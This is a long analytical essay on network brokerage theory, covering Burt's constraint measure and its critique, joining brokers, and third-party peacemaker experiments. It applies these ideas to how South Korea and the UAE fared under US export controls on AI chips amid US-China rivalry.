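Most of the evidence on structural holes relies on a measure called constraint. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* (Johnson and Sasson, 2026) casts doubt on this measure. According to the paper, constraint mostly reflects how many contacts people have and how evenly they divide their time among them. Neither requires a structural hole, because neither depends on whether the contacts know one another.

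Burt's constraint measure, on which a lower score means a better position, can favor a person with no holes to span over a broker. In a closed group of eleven people who all deal equally with one another, each person has ten contacts, no holes to span and a constraint of 0.36. A broker between two people who never deal with each other has a constraint of 0.5.

Johnson and Sasson multiplied out the square in the constraint formula. One part of the result is the sum of the squared shares p_ij, an index of concentration that economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It is low for someone with many contacts of similar importance. The other parts depend on ties among the contacts. When A, B and C all deal equally with one another, concentration accounts for 0.5 of C's constraint of 1.125, and the tie between A and B accounts for the other 0.625. In a group of three, where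 C can have at most two contacts, constraint does fall when the tie between A and B is missing. In a large network, some people have two contacts and others have forty, and this difference can outweigh the effect of ties among contacts.

To find out how often this happens, Johnson and Sasson generated 84,080 artificial networks of 5 to 400 members, with features common in real networks, such as tight clusters and a few members with very many contacts. In networks of more than 100 members with equally strong ties, the number of contacts accounted on average for about 110 percent of the variation in constraint. The figure can exceed 100 percent because other parts of the score partly offset this contribution. When ties differed in strength, concentration mattered most. Ties among contacts mattered more in networks of fewer than 70 members, but their effect on the total was still negligible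 because it tended to offset the effect of concentration.

Johnson and Sasson found the same problem in an example Burt used to explain his theory. A person replaces three contacts who know one another with three who do not, and constraint falls from 0.33 to 0.2, as it should. But researchers usually compare different people in one network, not one person before and after a change. When Johnson and Sasson compared everyone in Burt's two diagrams, the differences in constraint came from the number of contacts.

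Johnson and Sasson also repeated two earlier studies. In one, Burt had found that American manufacturing industries earned lower profit margins when their trade with other industries was more constrained. Johnson and Sasson reproduced this with 632 observations from 1987 and 1992. But concentration, one part of the constraint measure, predicted margins just as well as the whole measure did, and the other part, which reflects ties among the trading partners, had no clear effect. The original result also depended on leaving out small trade flows. With all of them included, constraint had no significant relation to profits.

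The other study covered investment banks that jointly sold new securities in the United States between 1979 and 2001, with 5,540 yearly observations. Constraint and concentration were almost perfectly correlated (0.992). Banks with high constraint had smaller market shares, as the theory predicts. But when Johnson and Sasson subtracted concentration from constraint, the remainder was associated with larger market shares, the opposite of the prediction.

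This makes much of the older evidence ambiguous. If managers with more contacts had better ideas simply because they hear more, whether or not their contacts know one another, managers with low constraint would still have better ideas, and a study like Burt's would still seem to support the theory. Johnson and Sasson did not reanalyze his 2004 data, but the number of contacts varied widely in it, from an average of 3.4 in the lowest rank to 12.6 among directors and vice presidents. Burt did check how often colleagues named a manager as a discussion partner, and this did not significantly improve the prediction of salaries. That is somewhat reassuring, but it does not separate the effect of having many contacts from the effect of having contacts who do not know one another.

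The theory could still be right. Johnson and Sasson take no position on it, and a poor measure can hide a real effect or suggest a false one. When they included every trade flow and examined the components of constraint separately, two components that reflect ties among trading partners were associated with lower profits, as Burt would expect, but a third was associated with higher profits. They recommend that researchers first control for the number of contacts and the strength of ties, then test whether structural holes explain anything more.

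The bargaining experiments avoid the problem altogether because the experimenters decided who could deal with whom, so they did not need to use constraint to locate the holes. The middle player's large share is good evidence that brokers can gain control over terms, at least when they can close only one deal. It is little evidence of whether brokers have better information, which is the benefit Burt's study of ideas was meant to test.

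### From managers to states

Burt's managers worked for a company that wanted its departments to cooperate and paid them for connecting those departments. A state that connects two others has no employer, so its reward has to come from those two states or from someone else who values the connection, and they may prefer not to give one. The findings on salaries and promotions therefore probably apply less well to states than the idea of the broker's position does. They may not hold for managers everywhere either. Johnson and Sasson cite a study by Zhixing Xiao and Anne Tsui, who found that in Chinese companies the managers with more constrained networks earned more.

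Pakistan was a broker of this kind before Nixon's opening to China. The United States and China had no embassies in each other's capitals, but they were not completely cut off, since their ambassadors had met 136 times since 1955, most recently in Warsaw. Nixon and Kissinger, however, wanted a secret channel that bypassed the State Department. Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, was on good terms with both governments and began carrying messages between them in late 1970. Kissinger flew to Beijing from Pakistan the following July.

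Yahya probably got something in return. In March 1971 his army began a campaign of mass killing in East Pakistan, and American diplomats there protested. In April Nixon told his officials not to "squeeze Yahya at this time." Historians disagree about how much the channel influenced that instruction, since Nixon also liked Yahya and distrusted India. Romania was passing messages too, so Washington did not depend entirely on Pakistan.

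The advantage was short-lived, because Pakistan's successful mediation helped close the structural hole from which it benefited. After Kissinger visited Beijing, the two governments set up a direct channel in Paris and had much less need of Yahya. In December India defeated Pakistan, and East Pakistan became independent as Bangladesh. Nixon sent an aircraft carrier toward the Bay of Bengal but did not intervene.

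Great powers can usually set up a direct link. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and within a year the two governments had agreed on a direct teletype line. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's terms, the link cost little compared with what was at stake. A hole between such powers is likely to last only where something else, usually politics, makes direct contact difficult. In 1970 Nixon could not easily have written to Mao openly, so he needed someone to carry the letters.

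A company or a manager is also easier to treat as a single party than a group of states is. Burt's research on industries suggests that producers earn the most when they are well organized among themselves and their suppliers and customers are not. A bloc of states whose members coordinate could have the same advantage between two rivals. If each member makes its own arrangements with both rivals, the positions reverse, and either rival can look for the best terms among the members.

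## Brokers who bring the parties together

A joining broker, or *tertius iungens* (Latin for "the third who joins"), is a third party that brings two others into direct contact or cooperation. Pakistan, for example, carried messages between Washington and Beijing until the two governments could talk directly. Obstfeld (2005) introduced the term *tertius iungens* in *Social networks, the tertius iungens orientation, and involvement in innovation* because most network research had focused on the advantages of standing between people who have no contact with each other.

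### Joining and mediating

Obstfeld's definition covers both introducing people who are not connected and helping people who already know each other work together in a new way. Neither requires a dispute, so an engineer who notices that two departments are working on the same problem and arranges a meeting is a joining broker but not a mediator. A mediator needs a dispute and can sometimes settle it without creating any tie between the parties, for example by carrying proposals between delegations that refuse to meet.

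A third party can also bring rivals together and then mediate between them. In January 1993 a Norwegian research institute brought two Israeli academics and officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to a country house near Oslo. Israel had banned unauthorized contact with the PLO until that month, so the meeting created a tie that had hardly existed. At first the Norwegians mostly left their guests to talk among themselves. By August Norway was mediating, and its foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, spent most of a night on the telephone relaying wording between the Israeli foreign minister in Stockholm and Yasser Arafat in Tunis.

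Joining can be brief or sustained. In brief joining, the broker introduces the other two parties and soon becomes unimportant, as Pakistan did. In sustained joining, the broker remains essential to coordinating them. Sweden came close to this with the seismologists. It proposed the group in which American and Soviet scientists met, and a Swedish scientist, Ola Dahlman, chaired the group for more than a decade.

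Obstfeld tested his idea in a division of a Detroit car manufacturer that was designing a new car. He sent a survey to its 440 professional employees, and 152 responded. He had identified 73 innovations in the project and asked people how involved they had been. Those who tended to connect others were more involved, and so were those whose contacts knew one another.

The second result seems to contradict Burt, who found that managers with separate contacts had better ideas. Obstfeld argues that separate contacts are a good source of ideas, but carrying out an idea takes people who will work together, and they are easier to find in a dense network. The studies also measured different things, since Burt's judges rated suggestions and Obstfeld asked about changes the company had worked on. However, Obstfeld's respondents described their own habits and involvement, so people with a flattering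 view of themselves may have overstated both.

### Where brokers stand and what they do

Burt's constraint score measures a broker's position, not what the broker does there. In *Brokerage as a process*, Obstfeld, Borgatti and Davis (2014) therefore separated the structure of brokerage from the behavior. They described three basic approaches: passing things between the other two parties as a conduit, exploiting their separation, and bringing them together.

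In *Brokerage and brokering*, Halevy, Halali and Zlatev (2019) use "brokerage" for the position and "brokering" for the activity. Brokering can mean connecting people who have no tie (intermediation) or changing an existing relationship (modification). Brokers can change a relationship for better or worse, mainly by using information or incentives. In this sense, a mediator who calms two angry neighbors is brokering, and so is a colleague who ruins a friendship with gossip, even though there was no structural hole to span between the friends.

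In practice, brokers combine these approaches. According to *How Do Brokers Broker?*, by Quintane and Carnabuci, people in brokerage positions pass on much of their information in short-term dealings with colleagues, where they tend to remain the go-between. They are more likely to put two people directly in touch when both are long-standing contacts. Introducing them makes sense if the broker expects to benefit later from having helped.

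*Network Brokerage* (Kwon, Rondi and colleagues, 2020), the fullest survey of this research, reviewed 170 studies. Most measured the broker's position, and far fewer looked at behavior. Brokers generally did well in pay, promotion and profits. The results for the people they connected were mixed. For example, job seekers who used an intermediary were more likely to be hired, but some brokers kept part of what their contacts would otherwise have earned.

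Kwon and colleagues found that brokerage was more successful when the broker could handle very different kinds of information and when both sides trusted the broker. They consider trust the weak point, because standing between two separate parties does nothing to encourage cooperation and may discourage it. One study they cite found that firms spanning more structural holes later obtained fewer patents. They also report an argument that brokers do better by keeping people apart in competitive markets with few ties, and by joining them where people already cooperate.

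### What the joiner gains

A broker that connects two parties closes the gap between them and so gives up its brokerage rent, which is what it gains from its position beyond what it would earn if the two dealt directly. It is therefore not obvious why a broker would ever introduce them.

A broker who brings the other two together may give up less than it seems, because many structural holes close anyway. Suppose a broker earns a rent of 4 a year, and at the end of each year there is an even chance that the other two will find each other. The broker's expected total is 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, which adds up to 8. The broker is therefore better off bringing them together if the reward for doing so is worth more than 8.

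A broker who brings two parties together may be rewarded with a share of what they produce. Suppose A and B produce 12 a year through the broker, who keeps 4, but could produce 30 by working together directly. The broker gains from joining them if it can keep more than 4 of the 30, or about 13 percent. Collecting that share is difficult because A and B have no need to pay for the introduction once they have met. The broker must either get a binding promise beforehand, as real estate agents do, or stay useful afterward.

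Obstfeld's car designers may have benefited by getting a part in more projects. In *Connecting and Creating*, Obstfeld, Bizzi and Kauppila (2021) found that employees who bring together people and their ideas also tend to improve their own creative performance. Both studies took place inside organizations, where a manager can see who made a project possible and reward them.

The joiner might also find new brokerage opportunities elsewhere. *Opening new brokerage opportunities while closing existing ones* (Kauppila, Bizzi and Obstfeld, 2023) reports two field studies of this. The first surveyed people twice and found that those inclined to join others later reached out to more colleagues. The second found that joiners also had more colleagues reaching out to them and held more brokerage positions. In both studies, joining was linked to these outcomes through network building, that is, looking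 for new contacts. Someone who only made introductions might run out of unconnected people to introduce.

These studies cannot rule out that sociable people do more of everything. But new structural holes seem plentiful inside organizations. Kwon and colleagues cite a study in which many more holes appeared over time than closed. By contrast, a state that has reconciled two great powers has no comparable pair to reconcile next, although it could still broker between the same two on other subjects.

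Reputation is the third possible reward, and has the least evidence behind it. Kwon and colleagues note that researchers had not yet explored whether brokers publicize their successes to attract more work. Norway's successes may have helped it in this way. It hosted talks on Guatemala in 1990, before the Israeli–Palestinian ones, and later had a part in peace processes in Sri Lanka and Colombia. But Norway was also rich, had few strategic interests in these countries and was willing to spend money on peace talks for years, so the parties might have accepted its help without the earlier successes. Its reputation also did not guarantee results in Sri Lanka, where the ceasefire collapsed and the government won the war by force.

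A fourth reason for a broker to reconcile two parties may be that their conflict is hurting the broker. Tatarynowicz and Keil (2026), in *Tertius Dolens*, call such a broker "the suffering third." They followed 2,735 listed biopharmaceutical firms and their alliances from 2000 to 2009, and used patent lawsuits to identify partners in conflict. Firms that stood between two such partners innovated less. Tatarynowicz and Keil attribute this to reduced knowledge sharing by the partners, higher coordination costs and damage to the broker's reputation. The harm was smaller for high-status firms, firms that also spanned peaceful structural holes, and firms with several kinds of ties to the two opponents.

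The middle player in the bargaining experiments needed only one of the two buyers, but a drug company may need knowledge from both partners. A third party that depends on both rivals therefore has a stronger interest in peace between them than one that can sell to the higher bidder.

### The Peacemaker Game

Halevy and Halali (2015) studied such motives in the laboratory in *Selfish third parties act as peacemakers by transforming conflicts and promoting cooperation*. In their Peacemaker Game, two disputants each choose whether to cooperate or compete, and a third player chooses whether to intervene. Intervention adds side payments that change the disputants' earnings. It also puts the third player at risk, because that player's earnings then depend on what the disputants do.

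In an invented example of such a game, a third party that intervenes spends 1 on the effort and collects 1 from each disputant who cooperates. If only one disputant competes, the third party also takes 4 from that disputant and gives it to the other.

| The disputants' choices | Third party stays out | Third party intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each; third party 0 | 5 each; third party +1 |
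| Only one competes | Competing side 8, cooperating side 0; third party 0 | Competing side 4, cooperating side 3; third party 0 |
| Both compete | 2 each; third party 0 | 2 each; third party −1 |

If the third party stays out, the disputants face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by competing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. If the third party intervenes, each earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does.

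If all three must choose at the same time, then with these numbers a disputant does better to cooperate when the chance of intervention is above two-thirds. The third party does better to intervene if it thinks each disputant is more likely than not to cooperate. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects an intervention, the disputants cooperate and the third party gains by intervening. If nobody expects one, the disputants compete and the third party would lose by intervening. If somebody else covered the cost of 1, the third party could never lose by intervening.

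Halevy and Halali ran six experiments on disputes between individuals and between groups. The mere possibility of intervention made disputants more cooperative. When the researchers reduced the third party's risk, many more third parties intervened, and everyone benefited. Throughout, disputants cooperated more often than third parties intervened.

Lee (2015) gives more detail in *What Makes Third Parties Intervene in a Conflict?*, an article for Stanford's business school. One of the experiments had 506 participants and four sets of incentives for the third parties. More than 80 percent of third parties who could only gain from promoting cooperation intervened, compared with fewer than 8 percent of those who could only lose. A third group could either gain or lose, and a fourth received a fixed amount whatever they did. In another experiment, disputants were more likely to cooperate when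 the chance of an intervention was higher.

Halevy and Halali also asked 206 employees to describe a conflict they had seen between two colleagues. Those who had stayed out of it remembered greater drawbacks and smaller benefits to intervening than those who had stepped in. This agrees with the results of the games but is weaker evidence, since people who did nothing have a reason to remember that acting would have been dangerous.

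The effect of paying a third party depends on what it is paid for. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes games in which one player could treat another fairly or unfairly and a third could punish. When punishing earned the third player money, cooperation fell, even before anyone had experienced punishment. The drop disappeared only when the rules limited punishment to unfair offers. Potential victims still tended to choose games with a paid punisher, which cut their expected earnings by nearly 20 percent. They apparently assumed that paid punishers would punish more and so make people behave better.

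In the Peacemaker Game, the third party profits when the disputants cooperate, so it largely shares their interests. A paid punisher profits from punishing, whether or not anyone deserves it. Outside the laboratory, an inspector paid for each violation could differ in the same way from one paid for each year without violations.

Third parties may also be lenient with someone whose success benefits them. In the experiment described in *Self-serving reward and punishment*, half of the third players overlooked a first player's selfish act when their own earnings rose and fell with that player's. When their earnings moved in the opposite direction to the first player's, a third of them left even a generous first player with nothing.

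### Sixty rounds

Testing whether peace lasts after a third party can no longer intervene takes more than one round. In *Third parties promote cooperative norms in repeated interactions*, Nakashima, Halali and Halevy (2017) had adversaries and third parties play for 60 rounds, which produced 7,200 decisions. Third parties could intervene only in the earlier rounds in one condition and only in the later rounds in the other.

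Third parties who could act from the beginning intervened often, and the adversaries kept cooperating after intervention became impossible. Third parties who had to wait intervened less often, but they still increased cooperation between adversaries who had already competed for many rounds.

Adversaries cooperated more after a round in which the third party had intervened, and third parties intervened more after a round in which at least one adversary had cooperated. This pattern can sustain peace once it has begun, but third parties were least likely to intervene after both adversaries had competed, when help was most needed.

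Cooperation survived within a single experiment, among players who had just learned that it benefited them. The experiment included nothing like a new government, a disputed violation or a sudden shift in power. The study shows that peace can become a habit that continues without a third party, at least for a while.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Third parties in these games could help or stand aside, but they could not make the quarrel worse. Evolutionary models can include that option. In these models, many players follow simple strategies, and higher-earning strategies spread through the population.

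In *Third party interventions mitigate conflicts on interdependent networks*, Song, Guo and colleagues (2021) simulated two connected networks, one of disputants and one of third parties. The disputants play a prisoner's dilemma. For a fee, a third party can turn this into a snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck behind a bank of snow. Each would rather let the other shovel, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. Disputants are still tempted to exploit a cooperative partner, but if their partner refuses to cooperate, they now do better by cooperating than by also refusing.

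Intervention increased cooperation in the simulations, and more cooperation in turn encouraged intervention. But third parties that never intervened did not die out, which allowed uncooperative disputants to survive too. The third parties were playing a snowdrift game among themselves, in which a player can benefit by leaving the work to someone else. For example, several countries that would all benefit from a settlement might each wait for another to intervene.

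In *Third-Party Intervention of Cooperation in Multilayer Networks*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2023) allowed third parties to be peacemakers, troublemakers or a mixture of both. Peacemakers weaken the disputants' dilemma and troublemakers strengthen it. In the invented example above, a disputant facing a cooperative opponent earns 8 by competing and 6 by cooperating, so the temptation to compete is 2. A troublemaker who paid 3 to anyone who competed would raise that temptation to 5. How interventions affect the disputants then influences which kinds of intervention spread. Guo and colleagues found that even a minority of interveners could raise cooperation.

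These models show which outcomes are possible under their assumptions, but they contain no evidence about how common troublemakers are. They also describe large populations in which unsuccessful strategies gradually disappear, whereas a third country dealing with two great powers cannot count on the less cooperative one being replaced.

### From small stakes to states

Experiments of this kind are good at isolating causes. When Halevy and Halali changed the third party's risk, intervention rates changed too, so it is reasonable to think that risk also discourages real third parties. The percentages are less likely to hold outside the experiment, because a government deciding whether to offend a superpower has more to lose than a student with a few dollars at stake, and it might also expect to gain far more.

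The rules of a game also give the third party powers that few states have. In the invented example, the third party takes 4 from anyone who competes against a cooperator, and nobody can refuse the penalty. No country can fine the United States or China like that. A country could offer them rewards from its own resources, or withhold something they need and face their retaliation.

The players also knew what each outcome was worth, whereas states hide their strength and intentions from one another. A state is also not a single player. Kwon and colleagues point out that researchers often apply the same theory of brokerage to individuals and organizations but have hardly tested whether it works the same way for both. On the Western Front in the First World War, opposing units often reached unspoken truces, in which they shelled each other at predictable times or aimed to miss. Commanders broke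 up many of these truces by ordering raids. *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime* (2026) models this kind of conflict between soldiers and their superiors. Enemies can learn to cooperate locally, but this cooperation remains fragile as long as the people above them gain from continued fighting. A third party that brings together scientists or junior officials from two rival states may succeed completely with them and still have to persuade their leaders.

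## What third countries gain from US–China rivalry in AI

South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are probably the strongest candidates for a rejoicing third in AI, a country that gains from the rivalry between the United States and China. South Korean chipmakers won exemptions from American export controls for their factories in China, and the UAE won access to large numbers of American AI chips.

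### Technological swing states

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, gives the fullest argument that countries in this position have influence. Tran calls them "technological swing states," after the American states that neither party can count on. These countries have considerable technical and political capacity but cannot impose rules on everyone else. Their strength may come from research, an important place in a supply chain, infrastructure such as undersea cables, or a voice in the bodies that set standards.

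Even developers cannot fully explain a large AI model's answers, and companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to disclose little. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits and certificates, which creates an opportunity for countries with trusted institutions. Governments also don't know which technology or set of rules will prevail, so they can benefit from delaying a commitment to either the US or China.

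Tran describes three strategies and illustrates each with one country. South Korea delays and hedges. It makes more than 60 percent of the world's memory chips and sent over half its chip exports to China in 2024, but it is an American ally. Tran compares South Korea's exemptions from American export controls to financial options, because they gave Samsung and SK Hynix time to see how the rivalry developed before they moved billions of dollars of production. The United States had a reason to grant the exemptions, since being too strict might push South Korea toward China.

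Singapore aligns selectively, working with the United States, China and the European Union on particular subjects without siding with any of them on everything. This is easier for Singapore than for South Korea because Singapore's strengths are in data centers, cybersecurity and rule-making, and revising a rule is easier than moving a South Korean chip plant. India translates between norms. When it hosted the G20 summit in 2023, it steered the discussion of AI toward development and inclusion, and Tran finds this language in later international negotiations.

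Tran uses network theory "as an analytical heuristic" and does not measure how much brokering each of the three countries does. Tran also doesn't claim that a more central position brings more leverage, or that the three governments planned these strategies. So we can't tell whether the countries gained influence from their position between the rivals, or would have had it anyway because they have capable governments and useful industries. India could set the G20's agenda because it was the host that year. Singapore can offer the same rules to everyone, which may win it business and respect but gives neither rival a reason to outbid the other. Only the South Korean case includes a clear concession by one of the two powers, so it is the best test of the theory.

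### South Korea's factories in China

Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to advanced plants in China. All these factories use American equipment, so they needed exemptions. SK Hynix had taken over the Dalian plant shortly before the restrictions, having agreed to buy it from Intel in 2020.

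| Date | What Washington decided |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | One-year waivers for both companies |
| October 2023 | Open-ended permission to bring in approved equipment |
| August 2025 | The open-ended permission would end on December 31 |
| December 2025 | Licenses for 2026 only, with limits on quantities |

The companies welcomed the 2023 decision as an end to the uncertainty. The South Korean president's office credited the decision to joint work by the government and the companies, and to the alliance with the United States (The Korea Times, 2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, said at the time that it had worked closely with Seoul to avoid disrupting supply chains (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

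The open-ended permission had lasted less than two years when BIS announced its end. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), a rule of barely two pages, deleted the factories' names from a list. The law did not require BIS to give notice or invite comments first. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that it would license what the existing factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. Reuters' *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported the new licenses on December 30, a day before the old permission ran out.

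South Korea obtained these exemptions partly because Washington needed its cooperation against China, but they only reduce a loss that the rivalry caused. Suppose a factory would earn 10 a year without export controls, 2 under a complete ban and 8 with an exemption. The exemption is worth 6 a year compared with the ban, but the factory still earns 2 less than it would without the rivalry.

South Korean companies may have gained more from the controls on their Chinese competitors. This would be Simmel's first passive form, in which one rival holds the other back and a third party benefits. But the benefit is limited because China's Yangtze Memory Technologies has become a stronger competitor despite the controls. In December 2024 the United States also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, closing a market that Samsung in particular had served.

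In 2023 the rivalry seemed to offer the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix a chance to sell more in China. China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American competitor, and the two companies were the obvious replacements. The Financial Times had reported a month earlier that Washington wanted Seoul to discourage them from filling the gap. South Korean officials said the companies would decide for themselves, but both had factories in China that needed American permits.

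### A $45 billion bargaining chip

SK Hynix tested its leverage over Washington in 2026. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, was planning to spend about $45 billion on two plants in Marcy, New York, to make flash memory, which stores data in phones and data centers. It made the project conditional on American licenses to equip an empty clean room in Dalian, China, since revenue from there would help pay for the New York plants. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that the company argued that equipping an existing room was not the same as building a new factory. The US government seemed to regard it as an expansion.

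Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The officials seemed excited about the investment at first, but in late October Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler still insisted that the United States did not want more American equipment adding to capacity in China. The Treasury, which also had to approve, was waiting to see what Commerce would do.

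On December 4 Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported that Solidigm had given up the New York plan and had still not received the Dalian licenses. The company was free to refuse Washington's terms, but refusing did not get it the licenses. It also had less to lose by refusing than before, because flash memory prices fell in November and the research firm TrendForce expects a surplus in 2027. One of Reuters' sources said the weak market had contributed to the decision, so we can't tell how much the dispute over licenses mattered.

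China offered South Korean chipmakers sympathy. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, quotes a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that urged them to resist American pressure. Lee notes China's interest in separating South Korea from the United States, but agrees that American policy puts heavy burdens on companies whose investment the United States wants. But China could not fully replace the American equipment, so it could not compete strongly with the United States for the chipmakers' cooperation.

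South Korea does not meet Simmel's condition of an equal and equally independent relation to both rivals. It needs American equipment and military protection, and it needs Chinese factories and customers, much like the film director who must hire both actors. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and could put real pressure on Washington by withholding it, but SK Hynix would lose its best customers. Refusing the terms for the factories in China would have left them to become outdated.

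Tran recognizes that South Korea's position is fragile but sees some protection in its top rank under the AI Diffusion Framework, an American plan of January 2025 that sorted countries by how freely they could buy AI chips. That protection disappeared in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the plan's new requirements, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

### Chips for the Gulf

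In October 2023 the United States began requiring licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, partly because it feared the chips would reach China. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, had investments in China and used equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. That December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both sides. The company sold its Chinese holdings and agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that the US and UAE governments supported.

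The chips came mostly after these concessions.

| Date of approval | Recipient | What it could import |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | Microsoft, for its UAE data centers | The equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for its UAE data centers | The equivalent of another 60,400 A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company | The equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each |
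| July 2026 | The UAE government and approved companies | Advanced chips without individual licenses |

These amounts cannot be added together, because a GB300 is many times more powerful than an A100, which dates from 2020. They are also smaller than planned. During President Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a framework that reportedly allowed up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies in the UAE. G42's November license covered about a third of its maximum share for one year. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those at home and to tighten its protections against chips being passed on.

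The July 2026 rule went further. It benefits G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies in the UAE, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The rule also moved the UAE into a group of favored countries, mostly NATO members and other allies. The UAE is the only country in the group that does not belong to the multilateral export-control agreements.

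The law firm Squire Patton Boggs thinks press reports overstated the change in the UAE's access. Licensing remains the general rule, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to approve each recipient by name. The text of the rule keeps the license requirement for everyone else (BIS, 2026). BIS ended the South Korean factories' permission by deleting their names from a similar list, so the UAE's access may not be permanent either.

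### Why Washington said yes

Rivalry with China helps explain the American decision. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that if the United States refused to sell chips to friendly countries, they would buy from Huawei. But Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia at the time. Kessler told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. As with Egypt's dam, worry about what its rival could offer later may have been enough to sway Washington.

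The US government had other reasons. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a defense partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The rule itself also mentions more than $1 trillion of UAE investment in the United States.

Critics point to the Trump family's business interests. The report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that under the same rule, the administration will "favorably review" chip applications from MGX, a state-backed investment company. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the rule. The family's connection to MGX creates an obvious conflict of interest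 but doesn't show that the family's interests determined the policy.

Saudi Arabia was just as able to turn to China as the UAE was. Its company Humain got the same license as the UAE's G42 in November 2025, but the 2026 rule did not move Saudi Arabia into the favored group. US rivalry with China may have helped both countries get chips, but it does not explain why the UAE got so much more.

The UAE could have refused, as it had before. In December 2021 it suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters because it objected to security conditions that reflected American worries about China. It could afford to buy aircraft elsewhere, but it had no comparable source of AI chips, so refusing in 2023 would have meant falling behind in AI.

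Of these cases, the UAE comes closest to being a rejoicing third. It had something both powers wanted, only one of them could have it on exclusive terms, and the UAE gained a lot by choosing. But the two were never equal options for advanced chips, because only the United States could supply them in quantity. By cutting G42's Chinese ties, the UAE also gave up much of its ability to threaten to turn to China, and its gains since then have come from being a wealthy and useful ally of the United States.

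### Dependence and permission

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) doubts that middle powers have much leverage in AI. It calls dependence on American and Chinese technology "unavoidable" and recommends four ways to manage it. A country can specialize in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two powers, share capabilities with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several sources. Specializing seems the most likely to win concessions from a superpower, since the aim is to become indispensable. Hedging mostly limits the damage when one supplier cuts a country off.

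Brookings cites Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots, as an example of how hard it is to escape dependence on the United States. Noetra has 44 investors, including some of Japan's largest companies, but its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so an American decision could still disrupt it. Third countries also have much less money to spend. Five American companies were on course to spend over $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, while the European Union's tender for up to seven large AI computing centers offered at most €10 billion of public money.

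Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their purchasing power for areas such as hospitals and electricity grids, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Liu (2026) is more optimistic about what middle powers can gain from partnerships that combine their different strengths. Both proposals would make these countries less dependent without requiring the superpowers to quarrel.

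Access is also worth less when a superpower can withdraw it. When a permission lasts only a year, Washington can attach new conditions at each renewal, and a company has to plan factories that will run for decades without knowing what it will be allowed to install. The sudden suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that access to software carries the same risk.

China can also impose controls on products made in other countries. In October 2025 it announced such controls on products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. It suspended the controls the next month after reaching a truce with the United States. Companies in third countries benefited from the suspension, but their governments had not negotiated it.

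Export controls create one opportunity for a broker, because Chinese AI companies want American chips that they cannot buy at home. A third country could host their data centers or pass chips on to them. Washington has been closing these routes. BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a license for advanced chips wherever they receive them. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, describes a further rule in November that sharply narrowed a fast track for third-country chip orders to stop Chinese buyers from using shell companies. According to the report, this could also hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking and South Korean packaging firms, so third countries may lose legitimate business as well as illicit business.

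### When the third countries are the rivals

The two superpowers can also play third countries against one another. American AI chips are scarce, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may buy them. Gulf governments that want the same chips therefore compete like the two buyers of a single DVD, with the United States as the seller. In 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion. Both had other reasons for these pledges, but neither wanted the other to become the region's main center for AI.

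American export rules also rank countries, much as Simmel thought the Incas gave supervisors slightly unequal ranks to prevent revolts. A government just below the favored group has a reason to seek promotion on its own instead of joining others to demand better terms. There is no good evidence that Washington designed the groups to keep countries from uniting, so they do not count as divide and rule. The United States can still benefit as the rejoicing third when these countries compete with each other, though they might have hoped to profit from its rivalry with China.

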